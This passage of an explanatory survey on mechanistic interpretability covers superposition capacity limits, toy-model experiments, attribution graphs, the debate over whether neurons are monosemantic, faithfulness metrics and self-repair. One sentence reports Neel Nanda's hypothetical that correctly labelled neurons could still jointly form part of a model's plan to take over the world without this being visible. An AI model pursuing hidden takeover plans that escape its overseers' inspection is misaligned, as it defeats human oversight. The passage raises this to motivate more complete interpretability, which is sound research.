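Hänni and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently wide MLP with random weights makes every pairwise AND readable. So being able to read "in French and about dogs" from a trained model's neurons doesn't show that the model uses this combination. The single-input pathways discussed earlier pose the same kind of problem, since they exist in any matrix.

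Depth makes the task harder because one layer's errors become part of the next layer's input. Hänni and colleagues require every reading to lie within a small distance of 0 or 1, because being able to separate "on" from "off" with a threshold isn't enough. In one of their examples, two features can each be separated this way, but no MLP layer can make their AND separable. To keep readings close to 0 or 1, they alternate computing layers with correction layers. With this design, a network of width $D$ can imitate logical circuits of width about $D^{1.5}$ over many layers.

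### Why computing needs so many more weights

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, found a limit that no clever design can get around. Suppose the same architecture has to be able to compute any list of $k$ ANDs, in any order, with only its weights changing between lists. There are at least $k!$ possible lists, and $B$ bits of weights can distinguish at most $2^B$ networks. So

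$$B \;\ge\; \log_2 (k!) \;\approx\; k\log_2 k$$

For a million ANDs this comes to at least 18.5 million bits. A network with a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per weight has on the order of $D^2$ bits, so $k$ can't grow faster than $D^2/\log D$, even though the same $D$ neurons could store exponentially many features. Adler and Shavit show that a similar bound holds even if the network makes some mistakes, and they give an exact design that comes close to it.

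This limit applies to networks that must be able to compute any list of pairs. A particular list may have a pattern that lets a much smaller network compute it. The design that computes all pairs produces about $N^2/2$ ANDs with only about $\sqrt N$ neurons, which is consistent with the limit because "every pair" is a single rule and no bits are needed to specify which pairs to compute.

The difference matters for language models because they learn both rules and arbitrary facts. In a related result on data storage, Morris and colleagues measured model capacity and found a roughly constant number of bits per parameter when the data had no pattern.

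### A network made of small networks

*Circuits in Superposition*, a 2024 post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, extended the idea from ANDs, which are very simple circuits, to small neural networks that can do any task. Its error estimates were wrong for networks with several layers, and two researchers published a corrected construction in June 2025.

The setup has $T$ small circuits, each an MLP with $d$ neurons per layer, and one large MLP with $D$ neurons per layer. $D$ is smaller than $Td$, so the circuits must share neurons. At most $z$ circuits are active on any input, and the rest receive zeros.

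Each circuit neuron is copied onto $S$ neurons of the large network, chosen so that two circuit neurons never have more than one of these in common. For circuit $t$ at layer $l$, a matrix $E_t^{(l)}$ of zeros and ones makes the copies, and a matrix $U_t^{(l)}$ recovers the circuit's values by averaging them. If $w_t^{(l)}$ is the circuit's own small weight matrix, the large network's weights are

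$$W^{(l)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} E_t^{(l)}\, w_t^{(l)}\, U_t^{(l-1)}$$

Read from right to left, each term extracts one circuit's values from the previous layer, applies that circuit's next step and writes the result to the circuit's neurons in the new layer.

This sum has the properties that made small circuits seem implausible. Each term has rank at most $d$, so the sum has rank at most $Td$. Once $Td$ exceeds $D$, the sum normally has full rank, even though every circuit in it has low rank.

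The sum is also much denser than its parts. With $D = 4096$, $d = 16$ and $S = 6$, one circuit's term is nonzero in 96 × 96 places, or about one entry in 1,800. Adding 400 circuits fills about a fifth of the matrix. Some zeros always remain in this version, because the rule about shared neurons limits the number of copies. The 2024 version also places the circuits along random directions in a residual stream, where even a single circuit's matrix has almost no zeros.

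The matrices also look unrelated from one layer to the next, even if every small circuit repeats the same step at each layer. This is because the construction assigns the circuits to new neurons at every layer. Otherwise, the same circuits would keep interfering with each other and their errors would build up.

On any one input, however, only the active circuits carry a signal. If four circuits are active, the signal occupies at most 64 of the 4,096 dimensions.

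### Where the noise comes from

The 396 inactive circuits can still affect the computation. Their activations should be zero, but their weights are in the matrix on every input and multiply any nonzero activation that reaches them.

The error begins with shared neurons. An active circuit writes to its own neurons, and some of these also belong to inactive circuits. When the network averages an inactive circuit's neurons, it gets a small value instead of zero. If the true signals have size 1, the typical size of this false reading is

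$$\sqrt{\frac{zd}{D}}$$

At the next layer, the inactive circuit's weights process the false reading as if it were real input and write the result to neurons that active circuits use. Each such contribution is tiny, but there are hundreds of them. Together they multiply the false readings by about $\sqrt{Td/D}$, which gives a typical error in the active circuits of

$$\sqrt{\frac{Td}{D}}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{zd}{D}} = \sqrt{\frac{zTd^2}{D^2}}$$

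This larger error first appears at the second layer. At the first layer, the designer can place every input exactly where it should be, so inactive circuits have no false readings to pass on, and the only error is the smaller one from shared neurons. An experiment with a single computing layer therefore does not test the main difficulty.

The average hides some unlucky combinations of circuits. To estimate the worst error over all circuits and all possible sets of $z$ active ones, the researchers treat the errors as independent draws from a normal distribution. The largest of $n$ such draws is about $\sqrt{2\log n}$ times the typical size, and here $\log n$ is roughly $z\log T$. Without the constants, the worst-case error is

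$$\sqrt{\frac{z^2\log(T)\,Td^2}{D^2}}$$

The following values are for $D = 4096$, $d = 16$, $z = 4$ and $T = 400$, again ignoring constants. The circuits have 6,400 neurons per layer in total, more than the large network's 4,096.

| Quantity | Size, relative to a signal of 1 |
|---|---|
| False reading in an inactive circuit | 0.13 |
| Average error in an active circuit at layer 2 | 0.16 |
| Worst-case error in an active circuit | 0.76 |

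An average circuit would work well at these settings, while the unluckiest would be close to useless.

These estimates assume that noise can't pass freely between inactive circuits. If it could, it would grow by a factor of $\sqrt{Td/D}$, or 1.25, at every layer. The construction prevents this by using the flat part of the ReLU. It requires the small circuits to output exactly zero when their input is close to zero, so a large-network neuron that serves only inactive circuits stays off as long as the noise is small. Noise can then pass only through neurons that an active circuit is using. As a result, the false readings don't accumulate, and the error in active circuits grows with the square root of the number of layers after the first. In the example, it reaches about 0.31 at layer 5.

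Noise may be one reason for circuits to be small. A connection that lets a signal through also lets noise through, so a circuit that used most of the network's neurons would pick up noise from nearly every other circuit. The researchers tentatively predict that any network computing in superposition over several layers gives each circuit a small share of the neurons. In a preliminary experiment, small trained networks connected circuits sparsely to neurons when the inputs contained noise, but not when the networks had one computing layer and clean inputs.

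### How many circuits fit

For every circuit to work on every input, the worst-case error has to stay well below 1. Solving for $T$ and dropping logarithms gives a capacity of order

$$T_{\max} \sim \frac{D^2}{z^2d^2}$$

A layer of the large network has $D^2$ weights and a layer of one circuit has $d^2$, so the number of circuits the network can hold grows in proportion to its number of weights. *Circuits in Superposition* sums this up as no superposition in parameter space. A model can't hold more separate operations than its parameters can specify, even though it can have more features than dimensions.

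If the network only has to store the circuits' values, the capacity is of order $\tfrac1d e^{D/(8zd)}$, which is exponential in $D$. With the same $d$ and $z$, doubling the width from 8,192 to 16,384 multiplies the computing capacity by 4 and the storage capacity by almost 9 million.

The gain from computing in superposition is modest at ordinary sizes. In the example, $D^2/(z^2d^2)$ is 4,096, but when the logarithm is included, the worst-case term reaches 1 at about 635 circuits. Giving each circuit its own 16 neurons would allow 256 circuits, so superposition multiplies the number by at most 2.5 here, before counting the constants. The advantage grows with the network's width and shrinks quickly if more circuits have to be active together.

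### A hand-coded test

In December 2025, researchers tested the construction by setting a network's weights by hand. Each small circuit rotated a two-dimensional vector $x$ by its own fixed angle $\theta$ at every layer, but only if a switch $\alpha$ was 1. The first coordinate, for instance, became

$$\text{ReLU}\big(\cos\theta\, x_1 - \sin\theta\, x_2 + 2\alpha - 1\big) - \alpha$$

When the switch is 1, the number inside the ReLU is never negative, so the ReLU leaves it alone and the formula gives an exact rotation. When the switch is 0, the number inside is never positive and the output is zero. The switch is necessary because a plain rotation would pass on any noise it received. Two further neurons per circuit carried the switch from layer to layer:

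$$\alpha_{\text{new}} = \text{ReLU}(2\alpha - 0.5) - \text{ReLU}(2\alpha - 1.5)$$

This returns exactly 0 if $\alpha$ is below 0.25 and exactly 1 if it is above 0.75, so it removes small errors. The researchers also had to change the construction because it relied on different circuits having uncorrelated weights, and the rotation circuits have many weights in common.

The main test put 557 circuits of width 4 into a network of width 1,000, which would fit only 250 if each circuit had its own neurons. An error of 1 meant that a circuit did no better than guessing the average. With one circuit active, the average error across circuits stayed below 1 for four of the five rotations, and every circuit's error stayed below 1 for the first two. With two active, the errors were all below 1 only for the first rotation. With three active, at least one circuit had an error of 1 or more even on the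 first rotation.

The error formulas don't account for how the failures spread. Once the noise on an inactive circuit's switch passes 0.25, the circuit starts to turn on. Its neurons then let through more noise, which turns on other circuits. The researchers call this a seizure. The formulas predicted small errors well but increasingly underestimated them as they grew.

One of the researchers estimates that the construction works when $T(d/D)^2$ is below about 0.004. The main test was outside that range, at 0.0089. For a network of width 1,000 with circuits of width 4, the limit is 250 circuits, the same number that would fit without sharing. In the 4,096-neuron example, the limit would be 262 circuits, only six more than without sharing, so 400 circuits would probably fail after a few layers. The gain would become substantial only in much wider networks. For example, if a network were 1,000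 times as wide as its circuits, the limit would be 4,000 circuits, compared with 1,000 without sharing.

These numbers apply to one general-purpose method that sets aside no layers for correcting errors, and a design for a particular task could do better. They are still evidence against the common intuition that a model can run an almost unlimited number of independent circuits because it can store an exponential number of features.

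The researchers suggest that language models can still store so many facts because looking up a fact may take fewer steps than the researchers' circuits do, which gives errors less chance to build up. Many facts also have the same answer. "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The capital of France is" both lead to "Paris", so the model could use the same neurons for both without distinguishing them. One of the researchers adds that early attempts to split GPT-2 Small's weights into simple pieces rarely found more pieces than a layer has neurons, which would put real models far below the theoretical limit.

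### Does training produce such networks?

The construction proves that full-rank matrices that differ at every layer can hold many small circuits, but someone chose every weight, so it doesn't show that training produces anything similar. The 2024 post acknowledges that real networks probably work differently, and that nobody knows whether real data is sparse in a way that favors sparsely active circuits. Hänni and colleagues' results have similar limits because they assume sparse features that are either on or off.

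The main evidence about training comes from a toy network that Braun and colleagues introduced in 2025. It has 50 neurons and must compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs, most of which are zero at any time. A network without superposition could compute 50 of the ReLUs perfectly and none of the others, for an average error of 0.083 per input. The trained network had an average error of about 0.06, so it seemed to be computing more functions than it had neurons.

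Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found a different explanation. The toy network first embeds its 100 inputs as random directions in a 1,000-dimensional stream. The directions aren't quite perpendicular, so when the network reads an input back from the stream, it also gets a little of the others. The neurons can reduce the total error by correcting this leakage. In effect, their target is

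$$y = \text{ReLU}(x) + Mx$$

where $M$ is a matrix of small, accidental mixing terms. When Bhagat and colleagues set $M$ to zero, the network no longer beat the simple strategy. A network that had already trained with the mixing terms lost its advantage as soon as they fine-tuned it without them. Making $M$ larger increased the advantage up to a point, and the neurons mostly worked in the 50 directions that $M$ amplifies most. The explanation isn't complete, because weights built by hand from $M$ beat the simple strategy but didn't match the trained network.

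In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then removed the mixing and trained on the fourth power of the error instead of the square. Under squared error, one error of 1 counts as much as four errors of ½, while under the fourth power it counts as much as sixteen. The fourth power therefore favours a network that handles every input fairly well over one that ignores half of them.

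With squared error, the network again handled only 50 of the 100 inputs. With every higher power of the error tested, from 2.5 to 8, it handled all 100 about equally well. The simple strategy's loss was about 28 times that of the network trained on the fourth power.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also explained how this network works. Each input activates its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to the sets of 10 to 12 inputs. The output weights detect which set is active. When they moved one input's activations onto another input's neurons, the network's strongest output switched to the second input in every pair they tested. They then rebuilt the network using only these sets and three adjustable numbers, and its loss was 1.13 times that of the original. As in the pentagon, the network reduces interference by shrinking its outputs, to about 81% of the correct size.

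The two papers agree that the original network probably doesn't compute in superposition. It remains unclear how far the second result applies to language models. The fourth-power network shows that ordinary training can find this kind of solution, and its overlapping sets of neurons resemble the random subsets that Hänni and colleagues designed by hand. But it has only one computing layer, so it isn't subject to the noise that limits deeper networks. Language models also train on a different loss from either network, based on the probability they give to the correct next token, and it isn't obvious which of the two solutions that loss would favour.

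Other toy experiments give mixed results. Shi and colleagues describe two-layer networks, trained on ANDs of sparse inputs, whose weights showed signs of Adler and Shavit's routing scheme. *Compressed Computation* (2025) also trained networks to compute pairwise ANDs with few neurons, but describes the resulting circuits as dense. In another experiment, a network with six neurons learned to recognise the names of eight athletes. Some neurons each helped recognise several names, as in superposition. Others avoided superposition by giving each first name a number and the matching surname its negative, so that correct pairs sum to zero. Two neurons can store any number of pairs this way if no name occurs in more than one pair.

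Evidence from language models is indirect. A deep network that computes in superposition has to suppress small errors, so slightly disturbing its activations should barely change its output. Hänni and colleagues cite experiments that found this insensitivity in GPT-2 Small, which they consider weak evidence of error correction. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) cites newer evidence that large language models correct errors in specific features. Suppressing noise would be useful to a model for other reasons too, so these results are compatible with computation in superposition but don't establish it. If models do compute this way, their weights should also contain many stray connections between unrelated circuits, called interference weights, which make it harder to read circuits directly from the weights.

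## How small are the circuits found in ordinary models, and are they real?

To find a circuit in an ordinary dense model, researchers run the model on chosen prompts and measure which activations affect the answer. The best-known early circuit found this way in a language model is the names circuit in GPT-2 Small, which Kevin Wang and colleagues described in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). It makes the model choose "Mary" over "John" in the earlier example.

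### The names task, with 26 heads and with two

The circuit has 26 of GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads, in seven groups. The duplicate-token, inhibition and mover heads came up earlier. Previous-token and induction heads provide a second way to detect that "John" is repeated. Two "negative" mover heads lower the score of the correct name, and eight backup heads become important only when the main movers are missing.

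To test the circuit, Kevin Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every attention head outside the circuit with its average over similar prompts that contained three different names. This preserved the information that a name should come next but removed which name was repeated. The MLP blocks ran as usual. The circuit kept 87% of the full model's preference for the correct name.

Attention heads are large units. Each one in GPT-2 Small has about 197,000 weights, so the circuit's 26 heads contain about 5.1 million, or 4% of the model. If you count each head separately at each token position, the circuit has only 1.1% of the available parts, because most of its heads matter at only one or two positions.

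The task itself can be done with a much smaller circuit. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025), Rabin Adhikari trained small models from scratch on only a symbolic version of the task. A model with one layer, two heads and no MLP got every answer right. One head had an additive role and the other a contrastive one.

Two heads could be enough. Suppose one head attends equally to the first two names and adds both to the prediction, while the other attends to the third name and subtracts it. For "John, Mary, John", John scores ½ − 1 = −½ and Mary scores +½. This works for either order of the first two names.

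So the size of the circuit in GPT-2 Small depends on more than the difficulty of the task. A model trained on ordinary text already has heads that do other jobs, such as completing repeated phrases, and it combines these to produce the answer. The names also appear in fixed positions in the symbolic task, but not in real sentences.

Automated searches can find smaller circuits by working with single connections (edges) instead of whole heads. The method in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) goes through a model's edges one at a time and deletes each one whose removal barely changes the output. On a task where GPT-2 Small has to complete a date range with a later year, the method kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier manual work had already identified.

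### Attribution graphs

Heads and MLP blocks take part in many unrelated behaviours, so later work moved to smaller units. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used the cross-layer transcoders introduced earlier to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin".

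Their diagram for this prompt shows two steps. Features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", which then combine with features for "capital" to activate a group that promotes the word "Austin". The diagram also shows a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to use a memorised association alongside the two-step route. To check the two-step route, Lindsey and colleagues turned off the Texas features in the original model and turned on features for California. The model then answered "Sacramento".

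Ameisen and colleagues describe how to compute such a graph. For a source feature $s$ and a target feature $t$, the edge is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s\to t}$ is the virtual weight between them on this prompt. The virtual weight adds up every linear route from what $s$ writes to what $t$ reads, including routes through attention heads. The input to a feature, before its activation function, is exactly the sum of its incoming edges.

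A transcoder only approximates the MLP, so to make the sum exact, Ameisen and colleagues add a fixed term at every layer and token position. This term, called an error node, is the difference between the MLP's true output and the transcoder's. They also freeze the attention proportions and normalisation factors at the values the original model had on the prompt. With these corrections, the graph reproduces the model's output perfectly.

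The error nodes guarantee the perfect match, so it isn't evidence that the graph is right. Ameisen and colleagues compare the graph to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point but can differ from it elsewhere. The evidence comes from their perturbation experiments on the original model, whose results generally agreed with the graphs, with some deviations. The earlier figure of a match on half of the prompts is for a replacement model without error nodes or freezing. Those prompts were harder than average because Ameisen and colleagues kept only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

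Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so if the transcoder misses a step, the graph shows that the missed step affected the answer but not what caused that step.

Freezing attention leaves a different gap, because the graph shows what information a head moved but not why the head attended to that position. When the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the word "National" has hardly any influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly on the attention patterns. On the names task, the graph would miss the inhibition heads' effect on the mover heads' attention, so it could show that the model copied "Mary" but not why it didn't copy "John".

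The diagrams in these papers are also short because the researchers simplify them in several steps. With the default settings, pruning removes about nine nodes in ten and reduces the explained behaviour by 20%. The researchers then sort the remaining nodes by hand into groups such as "Texas" and draw each group as a single box. Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The California experiment confirms that the Dallas diagram shows a real pathway, but the diagram is one of the successes and contains a small part of what the model computes on that prompt.

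### Circuits made of neurons

Transcoders take a lot of compute to train and are never exact, so it would help if the model's own neurons worked equally well as circuit units. Arora and colleagues tested this on verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. About 200 neurons nearly reproduced the model's preference between verb forms. At a given level of faithfulness, the neuron circuits were as small as circuits made of features from sparse autoencoders trained on the MLP's output. Those autoencoders had eight times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions. Results on two Gemma 2 models supported the same conclusion.

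Two changes from earlier work account for the result. One was to measure the neurons themselves instead of the MLP's output, as described at the start. The other was a better way of deciding which neurons matter. Both the old and the new method estimate a neuron's importance as

$$\text{importance}(v) = \Delta v \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

Here $\Delta v$ is the change in the neuron's activation between "The parents" and "The parent", and the derivative is how much a small change in that activation affects $m$, the preference for the right verb.

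In a deep network, the derivative at one point can be a poor guide to the effect of a large change. The older method, integrated gradients, averages the derivative over several points between the two activations. Arora and colleagues used ten points, and they cite earlier work that found the method noisy on deep models. The newer method, RelP, computes the derivative once, in a copy of the model with the nonlinear parts frozen at their current values. Arora and colleagues used this copy only to rank the neurons and tested the resulting circuit on the original model.

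Neurons looked somewhat less sparse than autoencoder features with integrated gradients, but the difference disappeared with RelP. The size of a published circuit is therefore an upper limit, because a better search method may find a smaller circuit for the same behaviour.

Measured by weights, these circuits are much smaller than the names circuit. Each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B has about 12,300 weights, so 200 neurons contain at most 2.5 million, or 0.03% of the model. But this figure excludes the weights of the attention heads, which run normally in this test.

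Arora and colleagues also repeated the city-to-capital study in an instruction-tuned version of the same model. They found small sets of neurons for the separate steps, such as getting from a city to its state, and changed the model's answer by adjusting them. This helps confirm the Dallas result because it comes from a different model and doesn't depend on a transcoder.

### The dispute over whether neurons are clean

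The neuron circuits would be easier to understand if each neuron had a single meaning. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that most do, and that the field was wrong to explain the exceptions by superposition. The idea of superposition was introduced with a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in the image model InceptionV1 in 2019. In that circuit, a car feature seemed to spread over several unrelated dog neurons, and the usual interpretation was that later neurons recovered the car from this combination. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads the combination. According to passages quoted by thezvi, the model has over a hundred neurons that detect a pose, and cars and dogs can share a pose.

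Cammarata's alternative is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one meaning and gains related ones during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the string "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think it mixed unrelated things.

The two explanations lead to different predictions about small networks. If superposition is right, a network with too few neurons should use the same neuron for unrelated concepts. Cammarata trained versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in smaller networks represented broader concepts instead. For example, a smaller network had one neuron for all cars where a larger network had several for different kinds. Newer architectural improvements also raised the share of easily interpreted neurons in the last layer from almost none to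 99–100%, without changing the model size or training data. This is good evidence that lack of space wasn't the main problem in InceptionV1, but InceptionV1 is an image model, so the same may not be true of language models.

For language models, Cammarata relies on a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, which produced the 90% estimate mentioned earlier. Another 7% or so of neurons had two related jobs, and 2–4% were still unexplained. Cammarata warns that these numbers depend on how many of a neuron's weak activations you include and what you count as one thing. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

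Neel Nanda objected to this flexibility. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Nanda found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Nanda thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. This is a reasonable objection because a person who keeps looking for a common theme can often find one. For example, a neuron labeled "pointed objects" may really represent that concept, or it may respond to a mix of things that the label happens to fit.

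Nanda also worries about completeness. In an example from Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects and a neuron for socks might together form part of a plan to take over the world, and correct labels for both neurons wouldn't reveal that.

Testing descriptions on new text partly answers the first objection, because a description that only fits the examples already seen should fail there. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) wrote short descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and gave them to another model. That model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, though, so a rough description might be enough.

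Tigges and colleagues also ran a harder test, in which the other model predicted the neuron's activation token by token. They then replaced the real activations with these predictions. For strong activations, this reversed 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, measured against the most that any such replacement could reverse. The descriptions also let them write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text. Their conclusion is milder than the essay's title. They acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic, and claim that a neuron's important activations have a small number of functions.

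In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic in November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron contributes to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking program John the Ripper. Its inputs are a mixture, but its output has a single, simple effect, which an automatic description of its inputs had missed. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled.

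Their finding about depth matters more for the puzzle of layer-specific weights. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. The architecture doesn't require this. If this holds generally, a circuit's connection from an early layer to a late one doesn't need a series of translations in between, even though each layer has different matrices.

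Shone and Dunlap also found that factual recall isn't very sparse. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact, so the circuit is large but readable.

None of this rules out superposition in the residual stream. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons that all write into a stream with 4,096 dimensions, so their output directions must overlap even if every neuron has exactly one meaning.

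### Readable neurons can still have dense connections

A label describes what a neuron responds to or promotes, but doesn't limit how many other neurons affect that neuron. Similarly, every employee in a company might have a clear job title and still exchange messages with everyone else.

Two studies tested how many neurons a model needs at once. Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the expert blocks of their mixture-of-experts model, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended this test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, measuring how many neurons each model had to keep on each token for the loss to rise by the same 2.9%.

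| Model family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Larger models need more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In Gemma 3, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%. With 286,000 neurons in use, about 40 billion pairs could interact on a single token.

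inneratom-ai also question how far the original result reflects the neurons themselves. Tigges and colleagues left one always-active expert block untouched. If you count it, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%, although ranking all the neurons together brings this down to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted similar tokens into the same expert.

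These numbers are not directly comparable to Arora and colleagues' 200 neurons, which only have to preserve a preference between two verb forms while everything else stays at its average. The 286,000 neurons have to preserve the whole prediction on every kind of text, with the other neurons set to zero. Zeroing also removes a neuron's constant contribution, so the larger counts may include many neurons that carry no information about the particular token.

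Strong connections between neurons are rare. In Wang's earlier count, 78,861 pairs of neurons in GPT-2 Small were closely matched, about one in 8,000 of the pairs in which a later layer's neuron could read from an earlier layer's. But many weak connections can together outweigh a strong one. If 1,000 equally active neurons each connect to the same neuron with only a chance-level overlap (about 0.036) and a random sign, their combined effect is typically about 1.1, more than twice that of a single connection with an overlap of 0.5.

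Training may well arrange a model's neurons so that the weak inputs cancel or don't matter. Labeling the neurons isn't enough to find out whether it does, so researchers have to measure the connections.

### What a faithfulness score depends on

The tests that support these circuits also have problems. A circuit can get a perfect faithfulness score of 1 without matching the full model on any single prompt, because the usual formula averages over examples before comparing the two. If the circuit's preference for the right answer were twice the full model's on half of the prompts and zero on the other half, the averages would match and the score would be 1. The scores of single prompts are therefore important too.

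The choice of ablation matters too. Suppose one part of a model, $P$, always outputs 5, and another, $Q$, outputs 1 or −1 depending on the input. A later neuron computes

$$\text{ReLU}(P + Q - 4)$$

which is 2 or 0. Replacing $P$ with its average changes nothing, so mean ablation leaves $P$ out of the circuit. Setting $P$ to zero makes the neuron output 0 on every input, so zero ablation makes $P$ essential. Both results are correct. $P$ carries no information about the input, but the neuron couldn't work without it.

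In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024), Miller, Chughtai and Saunders found that the faithfulness scores of published circuits were highly sensitive to seemingly minor choices, such as whether to ablate nodes or edges and which values to put in their place. They concluded that a score depends on the researchers' method as well as the circuit, because the ablation helps define the task the circuit has to perform.

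The 26 heads in the names task were found using averages over prompts with three different names as the baseline, so they explain how the model chooses which name comes next, but not why a name comes next at all. Explaining that too would require a different baseline, and the circuit would probably be bigger. This sensitivity to the ablation doesn't make the circuits artefacts, but a circuit's size is meaningful only when the ablation is specified. A later section describes a stricter approach, in which an adversary chooses what to ablate.

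Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument led to a further suspicion that a search over enough subgraphs will always find one that passes. There are around $10^{757}$ ways to choose 200 neurons from the 459,000 in Llama 3.1 8B, so an unrestricted search could find almost anything. Arora and colleagues instead ranked every neuron by its estimated importance and took the top of the list, so they had only the cut-off to choose. They then tested the circuit on sentences they hadn't used for the ranking. These sentences came from the same four templates, so the test shows that the circuit works on new examples of those patterns, but not that it works on verb agreement in general. They also obtained sparse circuits when they ranked neurons without matched pairs of sentences.

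### Backup parts

Measuring a component's importance by ablation relies on the rest of the model behaving as before, which it often doesn't. When Kevin Wang and colleagues removed the three main mover heads from GPT-2 Small at once, the model's preference for the correct name fell by only about 5%, because the eight backup heads took over part of their function.

In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found the same behaviour at the level of whole layers. When they removed one attention layer, a later one compensated, even in models trained without dropout. Dropout disables random parts of a model during training, so it would have been an obvious explanation for the compensation.

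Some of the compensation comes not from spare components but from the model dividing the residual stream by its length before the final step. Suppose the stream has 3 units in the direction of the right answer and 4 units in an unrelated direction. Its length is 5, so the answer's share is 3/5, or 0.6. Removing a head that contributed 1 of the 3 units also shortens the stream to about 4.47, so the share falls to 2/4.47, or about 0.45. If the length had stayed at 5, the share would have fallen to 0.4, so the division recovers about a quarter of the loss.

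Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured this effect across several model families in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. Changes in the scaling factor could restore up to 30% of a head's direct effect. Compensation was incomplete and varied widely between prompts.

The negative mover heads also contribute. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues showed that one of them lowers the scores of words that earlier layers already predict. When the main movers are missing, the prediction is weaker, so this head lowers it less. This reduction accounted for 39% of the compensation on a narrow task.

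All this makes it risky to ablate parts one at a time. A head can produce most of an effect on normal inputs and still seem unimportant when removed, because other parts compensate for its loss. Removing parts in groups helps with this problem. Kevin Wang and colleagues removed the same subset of parts from their circuit and from the full model, then compared the damage. If the circuit contains everything relevant, the damage should be the same in both. A simpler circuit without the backup heads failed this test. The full circuit of 26 heads did much better on natural choices of subset, but a search for difficult subsets still found some where the circuit and the model differed greatly.

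Whether backup heads belong in a circuit depends on what the circuit is for. They add little to explaining what the model does on an ordinary prompt, but someone who wants to disable a behaviour has to include them.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

A circuit that passes every test may not be the only one that does. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once: Is Mechanistic Interpretability Identifiable?*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) trained networks to compute logical functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The networks were so small that the researchers could list every possible explanation. Many different subnetworks reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and a single subnetwork often had several valid interpretations. When the researchers started from candidate algorithms instead, more than one algorithm fitted the same network.

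Redundancy can cause this. If two parts each add 1 to the score of the right answer and the model needs only 0.5 to choose it, either part alone gives correct answers. There are then two minimal circuits, neither of which describes what the model does. There can also be several interpretations because different procedures can compute the same function. For example, "$a$ or $b$, but not both" and "$a$ without $b$, or $b$ without $a$" always give the same result, so someone who looks only at inputs and outputs can't tell which procedure the network uses.

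Stricter tests can reduce the number of candidates. In the redundancy example, comparing scores instead of final answers would show that each part supplies only half of the effect, and would pick out the circuit that contains both parts. For the two versions of XOR, one can check whether any part of the network represents "both". The Dallas experiment is this kind of test, because it changes an intermediate step and checks for the specific wrong answer that the explanation predicts.

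Méloux and colleagues question whether an explanation needs to be unique, since one that predicts a model's behaviour and lets people control it may be good enough. That seems reasonable for practical uses, but less so for claiming that a circuit is the mechanism in the model. Listing all the alternative circuits is impossible in a model with billions of weights, so nobody knows how many equally good ones exist for verb agreement in Llama.

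### Comparison with random networks

The last criticism is about the units rather than the circuits. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing. An automatic scoring system rated the resulting features about as interpretable as those from trained models, across several model sizes.

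Autoencoders can find readable features in a model with random weights because text already has a great deal of structure, and random layers preserve much of it. The word "Paris" starts from the same vector every time, so its activations after a few random layers still resemble one another, and an autoencoder can learn a feature for them. That feature is readable even though the model hasn't computed anything useful. An interpretability score therefore can't show that a feature is part of a learned mechanism.

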